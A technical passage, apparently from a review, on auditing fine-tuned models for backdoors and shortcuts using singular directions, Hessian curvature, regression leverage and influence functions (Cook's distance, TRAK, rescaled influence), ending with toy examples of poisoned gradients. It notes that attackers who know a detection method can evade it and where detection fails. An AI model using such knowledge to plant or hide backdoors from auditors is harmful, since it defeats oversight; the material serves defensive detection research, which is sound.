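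A small singular value doesn't prevent a direction from having a large effect on some inputs. When a layer receives an input x, fine-tuning changes its output by

ΔW x = σ₁(b₁·x)a₁ + σ₂(b₂·x)a₂ + …

Suppose σ₁ is 10 and σ₂ is 1. An input with a component of 0.1 along b₁ and 3 along b₂ gets a change of 1 from the first direction and 3 from the second. The singular value measures how strongly the layer would respond to an input lying exactly along b_k, not how strongly real inputs, such as a prompt containing a rare trigger, point in that direction.

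Sun and Troitskii are cautious about where the shortcuts lie, because they didn't examine the small directions and there is no visible break in the singular values between the task and the shortcut. Removing most of an update also moves a model back towards its base version, which had not learned the shortcut from this data. They accept that this may account for some or even most of the improvement in any one case.

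Sun and Troitskii also built a case in which fine-tuning taught the model only the shortcut. They added a marker to every negative film review in the training data and to no positive one. The fine-tuned model got only about 51% of a balanced test right, compared with 87% for the base model. As they discarded more of the update, accuracy rose and the gap shrank, until the model performed as it had before fine-tuning. There was no set of directions they could remove to get rid of the shortcut and keep the task.

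*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) also supports this in theory, for a much simpler problem. It proves that a misleading feature eventually suppresses the real one when the misleading feature's correlation with the label is as strong as possible. So a shortcut can be a major part of what a model learns. How major probably depends on how well the shortcut predicts the training labels and on what else the model has to learn.

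### Steep directions that do little for learning

It is doubtful that the dominant curvature directions drive learning at all. Song and colleagues found that training stalled when they confined updates to the top Hessian directions, but continued when they removed those directions from the updates. They began restricting updates once the top directions held more than 95% of the gradient. The networks still had plenty to learn at that point, since an image classifier had reached about 53% training accuracy and a small transformer about 69%.

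The result is surprising because a small step against the gradient should lower the loss by about η‖g‖². If nearly all of the gradient lies in the top directions, nearly all of the improvement should come from them. Song and colleagues explain it by picturing the loss as a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. Steps along the steep directions only undo the displacements that random batches cause, as in their two-parameter example, and lasting progress comes from moving along the floor.

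Later studies support this result. *BSFA* (2025) rescaled the two parts of each update separately and found that training speed depended heavily on the size of the remainder but little on the size of the steep part. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeated the original comparison with several machines that trained separately and periodically averaged their results. Training stalled or diverged when only the steep part of the averaged update was kept, and continued as usual when that part was removed.

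The finding depends on how researchers define the directions. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) also divides parameter space into a small set of special directions and a large "bulk", but its bulk consists of directions in which a small shift in the starting parameters remains almost unchanged after training. Training restricted to this bulk failed unless it included about 4,000 directions, while training outside it worked almost as well as usual. Song and colleagues found the reverse for the bulk of the Hessian.

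An auditor who ranks examples by their gradients along a steep direction may therefore select examples whose strong gradients mostly cancel one another and have little lasting effect on the model. But Song and colleagues measured only the overall training loss in small classifiers. A backdoor affects few inputs and may barely change that loss, so their experiments can't rule out that a model learns one along a steep direction.

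### Movement with no example behind it

Trajectory directions record where the model went, but part of that movement may not come from the current examples at all. Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, measured this part in two small transformers that grokked. One, with 150,000 parameters, tracked how deeply brackets were nested, and the other, with 1.5 million, translated commands into actions. AdamW's update is exactly the sum of two terms:

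Δθ = Δθ_grad − ηωθ

The update has two terms. Δθ_grad is the step that Adam computes from the gradients, and the other is weight decay, with strength ω. Xu projected both onto v₁, the leading direction of five consecutive updates to the attention weights, and calculated each term's share of the energy, or squared movement.

Before grokking, gradients supplied 97.6% of the energy along v₁ in the bracket model and 88.7% in the command model. At grokking, the gradients' share fell to 5.3% and 0.2%, respectively, and weight decay supplied the rest. Xu describes a lasting change from learning to compression, but the change lasted only in the command model, where gradients supplied 2% of the energy late in training. In the bracket model, their share rose back to 87%.

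Squaring makes the switch look sharper than it was. Xu found that gradients and weight decay pushed in the same direction at grokking. If their shares compare the squares of the two movements, the gradients' 5.3% of the energy corresponds to about 19% of the distance, and 0.2% to about 4%. Even so, adding up the examples' contributions at that point would leave most of the movement along v₁ unexplained. Earlier examples shaped the weights that weight decay was shrinking, but the examples in the current batches did not cause the shrinkage.

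Xu still considers the direction important. Deleting the top two directions from the bracket model's attention weights lowered accuracy by 26 to 62 percentage points, while deleting random pairs had no measurable effect. But nudging the model along v₁ barely changed its output. Xu concludes that the model depends on which way v₁ points but not on the model's position along v₁.

A simpler explanation may be that deleting v₁ removes much of what the model has learned. Weight decay pulls the model along its own weight vector, so a direction that weight decay drives should contain a large part of the weights, while a random direction contains almost none. If so, the test shows that the weights matter but provides little evidence about recent movement along v₁.

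It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Xu predicts that weight decay will dominate the leading direction in large ones, but nobody has tested the split at that scale. Xu's experiments used a weight decay of 1, about ten times a common value for language models, and at most 2,048 training examples.

### What a clean top direction rules out

These results conflict less than they appear to. Zhong and Raghunathan looked for a behaviour that about half of the training examples taught, while Sun and Troitskii looked for a side effect of learning something else. A behaviour probably ranks higher when it accounts for more of what the model had to learn in fine-tuning, which would also explain the result for the marked film reviews. Song and colleagues and Xu studied the steepness of the loss and the model's recent movement, neither of which necessarily corresponds to a particular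 behaviour.

The studies of weight differences also vary widely in how many directions they count as "top" rather than "tail". Zhong and Raghunathan examined 20 directions, about 0.5% of the 4,096 in a Llama 2 7B matrix. Sun and Troitskii always kept at least 5%, which is about 180 directions in a matrix with 3,584. They would therefore have kept a behaviour in the hundredth direction, which Zhong and Raghunathan would not have examined.

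An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the leading weight differences can reasonably infer that an unwanted behaviour probably does not account for much of what changed in fine-tuning, but only if the auditor has a way to recognise that behaviour. When Zhong and Raghunathan audited models without a specific suspicion, they read the conversations that scored highest and lowest along each direction, so they could not have found a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in those conversations. Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid this problem by reading words directly from the weights, but they and Khilar show that an attacker who knows such a method can evade it.

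The value of a clean result depends on how often the method would have caught the problem. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance of a backdoor. If the method catches 93% of such backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.8%. If it catches only 20%, the chance is still about 8%.

Zhong and Raghunathan got their higher detection rate on fully fine-tuned models, with half of the training data teaching the backdoor. They report no rate for a backdoor taught by one example in a thousand. An auditor could estimate one by planting harmless backdoors in copies of the base model, using fewer poisoned examples each time, and noting when the backdoors no longer appear in the leading directions. The auditor could also fine-tune the same base model on clean data to see which of the remaining patterns appear without any backdoor.

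## Leverage and influence in regression, and their extension to neural networks

An auditor who finds a behaviour in a leading direction still has to identify the training examples that put it there. Statisticians solved a smaller version of this problem in the 1970s and 1980s by working out which observations determine a fitted regression. They distinguished leverage, which is how much an observation can move the fit, from influence, which is how much the fit would change without that observation. Linear regression has exact formulas for both. Attribution methods for neural networks approximate these formulas, and a regression with five points can show some of the ways the approximations fail.

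### The hat matrix

Linear regression predicts each response yᵢ as a weighted sum of the inputs xᵢ, with the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors. If the rows of X are the inputs and y is the list of responses, the weights and the fitted values are

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

ŷ = Ky, where K = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Statisticians call K the hat matrix because multiplying y by K gives the fitted values ŷ. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, recommended it for studying how each response affects each fitted value. The entry K_ij is how much fitted value i changes when response j increases by one unit.

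The leverage of observation i is the diagonal entry

hᵢ = K_ii = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

An observation's leverage depends on the inputs and not on the responses. According to MathWorks' *Hat Matrix and Leverage*, every leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages sum to p, the number of weights. One observation can therefore gain leverage only if others lose it.

The residual rᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ is the error that remains after fitting. A regression line through the origin, fitted to four copies of the point (1, 1) and one point at (4, 8), has slope 36/20 = 1.8. Because the model has only one weight, each point's leverage is xᵢ²/20.

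| | Each of the first four points | Last point |
|---|---|---|
| Input and response | 1, 1 | 4, 8 |
| Residual | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leverage | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Change in slope if removed | +0.042 | −0.8 |
| Change predicted without the 1/(1−h) factor | +0.04 | −0.16 |
| Cook's distance | 0.044 | 16 |

All five residuals have the same size, so a search for large errors wouldn't distinguish between the points. But including the last point nearly doubles the slope from 1.

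Residuals can be even more misleading than this. According to TIBCO's documentation for its statistical software, an observation with leverage close to 1 will have a residual close to 0 whatever its response. If the last point were at (10, 20), its leverage would be 0.96 and its residual only 0.38, compared with −0.96 for each of the others. Removing that point would change the slope most, even though its residual is the smallest.

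### The leave-one-out formula and Cook's distance

Linear regression doesn't need refitting to show what happens when one observation is removed. The exact change is

β̂ − β̂₋ᵢ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

where β̂₋ᵢ is the fit without observation i. For the last point this gives (4 × 0.8/20)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.16/0.2 = 0.8, as in the table. Without the denominator, the formula predicts 0.16, a fifth of the true change.

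The denominator arises because a point pulls the line towards itself. Suppose a statistician moves the last point's response down onto the fitted line, from 8 to 7.2, instead of deleting the point, and then refits. The slope falls by 0.16. The new line passes through 6.56 when x is 4, so the point is above it again. Moving the point down onto the new line and refitting lowers the slope by another 0.128, and the next repetition lowers it by 0.102. Each change is 0.8 times the one before, because the fitted value moves by a fraction h of any change in its own response. If the steps continue indefinitely, the changes add up to 0.16/(1 − 0.8) = 0.8, the full effect of deletion. Plain influence functions, which estimate the effect of slightly reducing an observation's weight, include only the first change.

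A point with high leverage has no effect on the fitted line if its residual is zero. If the last point were at (4, 4), all five points would lie on a line with slope 1, and removing the last would not change that line, although its leverage would still be 0.8. A point with modest leverage can also be influential if its residual is large. In an example from statsmodels' *Influence Measures for GLM Logit*, two observations stand out because of their residuals, not their leverage.

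Cook's distance, which Dennis Cook introduced in 1977, combines leverage and residual in a single score:

Dᵢ = rᵢ²hᵢ / (p s²(1 − hᵢ)²)

Here s², the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p, is 0.8 in the example. The distance measures how far all the fitted values would move if observation i were missing, relative to the noise in the data. The last point's distance is about 360 times that of any other point.

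### Copies hide one another

These diagnostics remove one observation at a time, so they can miss a group of observations that have the same effect. With a second copy of (4, 8) in the data, the slope rises to 1.89. Each copy has a leverage of 0.44 and a Cook's distance of only 0.4. Removing one copy lowers the slope by 0.09, but removing both lowers it by 0.89. With ten copies, removing one lowers the slope by less than 0.003.

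Poisoned documents that share a trigger are nearly copies of each other, so it is safer to group similar examples first and then estimate the effect of removing each group.

### Replacing inputs with gradients

Near its trained parameters θ̂, a network's output on an input x is approximately linear in the parameters:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ̂) + g·(θ − θ̂)

where g is the gradient of the output. The gradient now does the job that the input did in linear regression. Replacing the rows of X with gradients gives the leverage of a training example in a network:

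hᵢ = gᵢᵀ(GᵀG + δI)⁻¹gᵢ

The small positive number δ, called damping, ensures that the matrix has an inverse. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) includes a term of the same form for numerical stability when attributing the outputs of image generators.

The singular value decomposition of G shows how this score relates to dominant gradient directions:

hᵢ = Σₖ U_ik² σₖ²/(σₖ² + δ)

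Without damping, the fraction is 1 for every direction with a nonzero singular value, so a weak direction counts as much as a strong one. In the toy model with gradients (3, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1), the undamped leverages are 0.36, 0.64 and 1. The third example has the smallest gradient but the highest leverage, because no other example has a gradient component in that direction. With δ = 10, the leverages become 0.26, 0.46 and 0.09, and the third example ranks last.

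So light damping favours unusual examples, and heavy damping favours examples with large components along the dominant directions. Neither setting isolates a single direction, because doing that requires measuring each example's share of that direction alone.

The scores also depend on whether the matrix holds gradients of the loss or of the output. For a model with a single output, the loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by an error term. If the loss is half the squared residual, for example, the loss gradient is −rᵢgᵢ. A matrix of loss gradients therefore gives a low score to any example that the model already fits well, however strongly that example could move the model. A measure of leverage that ignores the error needs output gradients. A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, so the auditor must first choose a single number to differentiate.

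### Pregibon's one-step formula

Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, has no exact leave-one-out formula. Removing an example removes its contribution to the curvature of the loss, but it also shifts the parameters, which changes the contributions of the remaining examples. In 1981 Daryl Pregibon proposed an approximation that accounts for the removed contribution but ignores the changes in the others. It takes a single step of Newton's algorithm, which replaces the loss with a quadratic approximation and moves to its minimum.

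If pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i and yᵢ is 1 or 0, removing the example changes the log-odds predicted for a new input by about

−(yᵢ − pᵢ) x_newᵀH⁻¹xᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ

and H is the Hessian, Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)xⱼxⱼᵀ. This is the regression formula with each example weighted by p(1 − p), which is largest when the model is least certain. Leverage in logistic regression therefore depends on the fitted probabilities, and through them indirectly on the labels.

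Suppose a model with one parameter estimates the log-odds of a yes from eight yeses and two noes. Each example has a leverage of 0.1. Removing a yes lowers the log-odds by 0.134, and the one-step formula predicts 0.139. Removing a no raises them by 0.69, but the formula predicts only 0.56, or 0.50 without the leverage factor.

This fits the statsmodels guidance that one-step measures are usually accurate for small changes but underestimate large ones, though influential observations still stand out. Breheny's lecture notes on regression give a similar warning about very influential points. Statistical software still uses the method. SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* includes diagnostics that adapt Cook's distance to the one-step estimate, and SAS's *Regression Diagnostics* gives one of them as the squared standardised residual times h/(1 − h).

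### How TRAK adapts the formula

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, applied Pregibon's formula to neural networks. Their method first linearises the trained network, so that attribution becomes a problem about logistic regression on gradients. It then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks it from d numbers to k. Finally, it scores each training example by

eᵢ φ_newᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ

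where φᵢ is the shrunken gradient of example i, Φ is the matrix of all of them and eᵢ is the derivative of the example's loss with respect to the output, an error term. TRAK also averages over several trained models and sets small scores to zero.

The score leaves out both the 1 − hᵢ denominator and the p(1 − p) weights. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Park and colleagues dropped them because they made little difference to performance. That is plausible when all examples have similar leverage, since dividing every score by nearly the same number preserves the ranking. It is less safe to assume this when auditing for a few unusual examples.

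Tong and colleagues analysed the full formula, including the denominator, and measured the error from each step. They compared queries identical to a training example with queries unrelated to the training data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they proved that an example's true influence is of order B²/n for identical queries and at most of order B/n for unrelated ones, where n is the number of training examples and B is the length of the true parameter vector. They expect B to be large in a large model.

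The leave-one-out formula has an error smaller than the influence by a factor of about √n. Linearisation adds a larger error, which can be as large as the influence itself. In a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters, linearisation made the 5th and 95th percentiles of influence in the identical case 62% and 79% too high. The identical and unrelated cases were still well separated, so linearisation distorted the sizes of the scores much more than their broad ranking.

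Projection can remove that separation. It multiplies the influence by about k/d in the identical case, but only by about √(k/d) in the unrelated case. The two cases stay distinct only if k is much larger than d/B². In the simulation, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of influence in the identical case by the 95th percentile in the unrelated case. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influence and 1.42 when projection kept three quarters of the dimensions. It fell to 0.89 with a quarter of them and 0.42 with a tenth, so some unrelated examples outscored identical ones.

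Language models need much heavier compression than this. If the same condition applied to a model with a billion parameters, reducing each gradient to k = 10,000 numbers would be safe only if B² were far above 100,000. The main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, so they don't strictly cover such a model, but they are still a reason for an auditor to repeat the scoring with a larger k and check whether the top examples stay the same.

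### Restoring the leverage factor

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, put back the factor that plain influence leaves out. To predict the effect of removing a set of examples T, there are at least three options, where g is now the gradient of the loss:

- **Plain influence** adds up H⁻¹gᵢ over the set, with the Hessian of the full dataset.
- **A Newton step** computes H₋T⁻¹Σgᵢ, where H₋T is the Hessian without the whole set.
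- **Rescaled influence** adds up H₋ᵢ⁻¹gᵢ, removing only example i from the Hessian each time.

The Newton step is exact for linear regression but requires a new matrix inverse for every set. Rescaled influence avoids this in linear and logistic regression, because each term is the plain influence divided by 1 − hᵢ. As with plain influence, a set's score is the sum of its examples' scores, so an auditor can find the set with the largest predicted effect by taking the examples with the highest scores.

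Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the methods on five datasets of images, sounds and emails. They turned each item into a fixed list of features, trained a logistic regression on these, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples and retrained. The removed sets included random examples, clusters of similar ones and examples with high influence scores. Rescaled influence mostly matched the effect of retraining, while plain influence usually predicted too small a change. On photographs of cats and dogs, plain influence also ranked some of the sets in the wrong order.

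The size of the improvement depended on the leverages. When there were many more examples than features, or when regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) was strong, plain and rescaled influence were nearly the same. Rescaled influence was less accurate on the sound recordings and on the smallest samples of film reviews.

These results help explain why plain influence often ranks examples well but underestimates their effects. If every example has a leverage of about 0.8, every plain score is about a fifth of the true effect, so the ranking is still right. The ranking fails when leverage varies, and a planted example may well have unusual leverage.

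Rubinstein and Hopkins also found that some simple data poisoning attacks mislead plain influence functions but not the rescaled version. Plain influence tended to underestimate the effect of removing the planted example, and rescaled influence came much closer. The experiment didn't measure how often an auditor would have caught the poison, and the researchers don't expect rescaled influence to be a secure general defence.

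Rescaling doesn't solve the problem of copies either. In the regression with two points at (4, 8), the rescaled scores predict that removing both would lower the slope by 0.18, but removing them actually lowers it by 0.89, because each score is calculated with the other copy still in the data.

In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) later analysed how the errors grow in logistic regression with random Gaussian inputs. They assumed that the number of examples n is far larger than both d² and k², where d is the number of parameters and k is the number of removed examples. For random removals, the Newton step's typical error is of order kd/n². When d is larger than k, the difference between plain influence and the Newton step is about √(d/k) times that error. With one removed example and 100 parameters, the difference is roughly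 ten times the error, ignoring constants and logarithms.

They also proposed multiplying the rescaled scores by n/(n − k), because removing k random examples shrinks the total curvature by about that factor. On simulated data and film reviews, this made the predictions for random removals substantially more accurate, especially for large sets. It helps much less when the removed examples are similar. For the two copies, it raises the predicted change only from 0.18 to 0.27.

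### Changing a label instead of removing an example

All of these methods estimate what would happen if an example were missing or had less weight. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, studied what would happen if its label were different. Their target-response Jacobian J has the entries

J_ij = ∂ŷᵢ/∂yⱼ

which measure how far prediction i moves when training label j changes by a small amount. In linear regression, with predictions made at the training inputs, J is the hat matrix.

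To derive J for a network, they start from a trained model at which the gradient of the total loss is zero. Changing label j slightly shifts that gradient by an amount cⱼ, so the parameters must move by −H⁻¹cⱼ to bring it back to zero. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of a prediction gives the change in the prediction. Changing the weight of example j instead leads to the same calculation, with the example's loss gradient bⱼ in place of cⱼ. For squared error and logistic loss, bⱼ is exactly rⱼcⱼ. The influence matrix, whose entries are the effects of each example's weight on each prediction, is therefore

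influence = J diag(r)

where diag(r) multiplies each column of J by that example's residual. In the five-point regression, the entries of J for the prediction at x = 4 are 0.2 for each of the first four points and 0.8 for the last. Multiplying by the residuals gives influences of −0.16 and 0.64.

The identity extends the distinction between leverage and influence to any model at a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible. The diagonal of J, calculated at the training inputs, is the generalised leverage that Wei and colleagues defined in 1998 for models fitted by maximum likelihood. It measures how much a model's prediction on an example changes when that example's label changes. The identity describes small changes in an example's weight, so it omits the 1/(1 − h) factor, which is still needed to calculate the effect of deleting an example entirely.

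Influence therefore goes to zero for an example that the model fits perfectly, even if changing its label would change the model a lot. For a classifier with several classes, influence is also the same whichever class the new label names. Geertsema and Geertsema compared influence and J with refitted models, using an R² that is 1 for perfect predictions and below 0 for predictions worse than a constant guess. J scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on three tabular datasets and 0.92 on handwritten digits, while influence scored below zero on all four.

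The tests changed labels, and influence functions aren't designed to predict the effect of that, so the low scores are not evidence that influence fails to predict the effect of removing examples. The tests also used small networks with a single hidden layer. Geertsema and Geertsema expect TRAK to have the same weaknesses because its scores contain the same error term, but they didn't test it. J is the more relevant measure for an auditor who plans to correct labels they suspect are wrong.

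### Where the regression analogy breaks

Language models are usually fine-tuned with many more parameters than examples. Rosser's gradient matrix, for instance, had 5,000 rows and 2.2 million columns. If no gradient in such a matrix is a linear combination of the others, every undamped leverage is 1. The model can then fit any set of labels perfectly, so the residuals can also reach zero, and the leave-one-out formula becomes 0/0. Damping makes the scores finite and different from one another, but their ranking then depends partly on δ.

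The formulas can work even when a model has more parameters than training examples. Rescaled influence worked well on one of Rubinstein and Hopkins's image datasets, which had 2,048 features and 1,800 examples. The loss was convex, so any local minimum was also a global minimum, and mild regularisation picked out a single best model.

The number of parameters may also matter less than how the gradients compare with the curvature. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound on the squared sampling error of influence functions, in models such as logistic regression, that is proportional to p⋆²/n. The effective dimension p⋆ is the average of gᵀH⁻¹g over the data. This average resembles a leverage and can be much smaller or larger than the number of parameters. The result assumes a unique best model.

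A neural network's loss isn't convex, so a model retrained without an example may reach a different minimum for reasons unrelated to that example. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that, under certain conditions, such a loss still has a minimum near the Newton step after the example is removed, but they don't prove that training will find it. Geertsema and Geertsema avoided this problem by starting each refit from the original parameters, which is an easier test than retraining from a random start.

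A non-convex loss can also curve downwards in some directions, and then a Newton step may lead away from a minimum. Researchers often replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is built from output gradients, as GᵀG is, and has no negative curvature. The replacement reduces accuracy. In the digit experiment, it lowered J's score from 0.92 to 0.74.

The formulas also assume that training has finished, meaning that the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Developers often stop earlier. Suppose the five-point regression starts with a slope of 0 and takes a single gradient step, which brings the slope to 1.5. Without the last point, the same step would bring it to 0.17, so removing the point lowers the slope by 1.33. For the model with slope 1.5, the leave-one-out formula predicts a fall of 2, and plain influence predicts a fall of 0.4. When training stops early, the effect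 of removing an example also depends on the starting point and the number of steps, which neither calculation uses.

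## Measuring one example's contribution to a direction

Leverage and influence describe how an example affects a whole fit, but an auditor who has found a suspicious direction, v, needs to know how much each example contributes to v. There are at least three ways to measure this. An example's share is the fraction of the squared gradient along v that it supplies at one checkpoint. Its accumulated contribution is the distance it moved the model along v during training. Its effect on the direction is how far v would turn without the example. These measures often disagree, and a poisoned example can score zero on one and rank first on another.

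### Share of the gradient along a direction

When v is the kth singular direction of the gradient matrix, example i's share is

U_ik² = (gᵢ·v_k)² / σ_k²

Each column of U has length 1, so the examples' shares of a direction add up to 1. In the toy model with gradients (3, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1), the shares of the leading direction are 0.36, 0.64 and 0. An example's undamped leverage within the directions that the auditor keeps is the sum of its shares of them.

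Share is easy to calculate, but it ignores sign, so two examples whose contributions cancel can both have large shares. It also describes only one point in training, so an example that drove the direction early on can have a share close to zero once the model has learned that example.

The auditor can also calculate shares for a direction that came from somewhere else, such as a weight difference, by dividing (gᵢ·v)² by its total over all examples. These shares also add up to 1, but summing an example's shares over several directions generally no longer gives its leverage.

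### Accumulated contribution to the movement

Under plain SGD, the dot product of one training step with v is

v·(θ_{t+1} − θ_t) = −(η_t/B) Σ v·gᵢ(θ_t)

where the sum covers the examples in the batch. When the auditor adds up all the steps, the intermediate positions on the left cancel and leave only the end point minus the starting point. Grouping the right side by example then gives

v·(θ_T − θ_0) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N, where cᵢ = −Σ_t (η_t/B) v·gᵢ(θ_t)

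The sum for cᵢ covers the steps that used example i. cᵢ is positive if the example pushed the model towards v and negative if it pushed the model away from v.

TracIn is the same calculation, up to sign, with the gradient of a query in place of v. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) derives it in the same way, from a single SGD step. Geertsema and Geertsema point out that every term in TracIn includes the example's error at the corresponding checkpoint. The terms in cᵢ also include this error, so an example stops contributing once the model fits it.

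The sum no longer works so neatly with the optimizers that developers normally use. A step of AdamW, as *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) writes it out, is

θ_{t+1} = (1 − η_tω)θ_t − η_t m̂_t / (√ŝ_t + ε)

Here ω is the strength of weight decay, m̂_t is a running average of recent gradients, ŝ_t is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

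Weight decay moves the model along v by −η_tω v·θ_t. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) notes that this term is the same for every example, so it can't change how examples rank at a given step. It can still account for most of the movement, as it did in Xu's small models around grokking, so the auditor should report it separately.

If momentum keeps 90% of the running average at each step, an example's gradient makes only a tenth of its total contribution to the weight updates in the step that uses the example. The rest comes in later steps, and a complete log can trace it back to that example rather than to the examples in the later batches. A log that starts halfway through training can't trace the momentum that had already built up.

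Adam's division is harder to handle because the denominator depends on all the examples together. Suppose Adam's first step uses two examples whose gradients for one parameter are 1 and 3. Adam divides their average, 2, by its absolute value, so the parameter moves by the learning rate η. Splitting the step in proportion to the gradients credits the second example with three quarters of that movement. But without that example, the average would be 1, Adam would divide it by 1, and the parameter would still move by η.

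Researchers have found several ways to divide up Adam's steps anyway:

- *ExPLAIND* (2025) gives an exact decomposition of a model's predictions over examples and training steps, with weight decay as a separate term.
- *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) approximates each step by separating the current gradients from a history term that all the examples share.
- *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) splits gradients into three components, not into examples, and makes them add up by applying the same adaptive learning rate to each.

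All of these methods account for the updates made during training. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* instead estimates the effect of removing an example by subtracting its gradient before the optimizer processes it, so that the optimizer's denominator changes too.

Correcting for Adam may matter less for ranking examples than for computing exact totals. According to *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Adam's rescaling can change the order of examples with similar scores, but the SGD formula keeps most of its practical value.

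### Effect on the direction itself

Removing an example can also change which direction is dominant. In 1985 Critchley studied this problem for principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of GᵀG/N, largest first, and let y_k = g·v_k be an example's gradient component along the kth eigenvector. If the example's weight in the average rises by a small amount ε, at the expense of the others, then

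change in v₁ ≈ ε [y₁y₂/(λ₁ − λ₂) v₂ + y₁y₃/(λ₁ − λ₃) v₃ + …]

change in λ₁ ≈ ε (y₁² − λ₁)

Deleting one of N examples corresponds to ε = −1/(N − 1). *Cauchy robust principal component analysis with applications to high-dimensional data sets* (Fayomi, Pantazis and colleagues, 2022) gives equivalent formulas for centred data.

Each term in the first formula is zero unless the example's gradient has both a component along v₁ and a component along another direction. A gradient exactly along v₁ therefore strengthens that direction without turning it, and a gradient perpendicular to v₁ doesn't turn it either. For a gradient of fixed length in two dimensions, the turn is greatest when the gradient is at 45 degrees to v₁.

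The denominators are the spectral gaps. In the earlier example, where the squared singular values were 10 and 4 and the auditor added the gradient (0.71, 0.71), the formula predicts a turn of 0.5/6 radians, or 4.8 degrees, and the actual turn was 4.7 degrees. With squared singular values of 10 and 9.9, the formula predicts an impossible 286 degrees, while the actual turn is 42 degrees. A huge score still indicates that the direction is unstable, but its size is not a reliable estimate of how far the direction turns.

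Doubling a gradient's length quadruples its predicted effect, and Fayomi and colleagues prove that the effect has no upper limit. They propose a version of principal component analysis that gives outliers less weight. An auditor could use a similar method to find the directions of the ordinary data and then look for examples far from them, but a robust method used alone might hide poisoned examples.

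Prendergast (2008), in *A note on sensitivity of principal component subspaces*, derived a score for an example's effect on a whole group of K directions:

(1/K) Σ_j Σ_r y_j²y_r² / (λ_j − λ_r)²

where j runs over the directions inside the group and r over those outside. Only the gaps between the group and the remaining directions appear in the formula, so two equal eigenvalues inside the group cause no trouble. The score is zero if the gradient lies wholly inside the group's span or wholly outside it.

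### Ten gradients

Suppose eight clean examples have the gradient (1, 0) and two poisoned ones have (0, 1). Without centring, GᵀG is [8 0; 0 2], so only the clean examples contribute to the top direction, (1, 0), and only the poisoned ones contribute to the second, (0, 1). If the auditor keeps both directions, each poisoned example has a leverage of 1/2 and each clean one has 1/8, but if the auditor keeps only the top direction, the poisoned examples have a leverage of zero.

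The average gradient is (0.8, 0.2). Subtracting it leaves (0.2, −0.2) for each clean example and (−0.8, 0.8) for each poisoned one, so all ten centred gradients lie along (1, −1)/√2, the direction that separates clean examples from poisoned ones. Their squared lengths are 0.08 for each clean example and 1.28 for each poisoned one. The two poisoned examples therefore account for 2.56 of the total 3.2, or 80%.

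The accumulated contributions are quite different. If the model takes one SGD step on all ten examples with a learning rate of 1, it moves by (−0.8, −0.2). Along the contrast direction, each clean example contributes −0.071 and each poisoned one +0.071. The total is −0.42, so the model moves in the opposite direction to the poisoned examples' contributions. The poisoned examples stand out in the centred matrix because they differ from the average, not because they moved the model furthest.

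| Measure | Each clean example | Each poisoned example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top direction, uncentred | 0.125 | 0 |
| Leverage over both directions, uncentred | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Share of the top direction, centred | 0.025 | 0.4 |
| Contribution along the centred direction in one step | −0.071 | +0.071 |
| Turn in the top direction if removed, centred or not | 0 | 0 |

When poisoned examples are rarer, their share of the contrast is even larger. If a fraction f of the examples is poisoned and the gradients within each group are identical, the poisoned group's share is 1 − f. If one example in a thousand is poisoned, that share is 99.9%.

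The contrast between poisoned and clean gradients may no longer be a leading direction. The variance along it is f(1 − f)d², where f is the fraction of examples that are poisoned and d is the distance between the two groups' gradients. Clean gradients also vary among themselves. If their standard deviation along some other direction is s, the contrast ranks above that direction only when f(1 − f)d² is larger than s². With one poisoned example in a thousand, d has to be more than about 32 times s.

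Larger poisoned gradients can also determine the top uncentred direction. If they are (0, 3), GᵀG becomes [8 0; 0 18] and the top direction is (0, 1), the direction of the poisoned gradients. The undamped leverages are still 1/2 for each poisoned example and 1/8 for each clean one.

Deleting one of these poisoned examples leaves [8 0; 0 9], so the top direction stays at (0, 1). Deleting both leaves [8 0; 0 0], and the top direction switches to (1, 0). The influence function predicts that deleting either example won't turn the direction, because both examples are aligned with it. The sum of the two predictions is therefore also zero and misses the switch.

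An auditor can see this risk in the eigenvalues. Each poisoned example contributes 9 of the 18, and the gap between the squared singular values is 10, so deleting one example can't close the gap but deleting two can. An auditor who suspects a group of examples should therefore compare the group's total squared gradient along v with the gap. *A note on switching eigenvalues under small perturbations* (2022) discusses such changes in eigenvalue order in dimension reduction.

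### Earlier attempts on trained models

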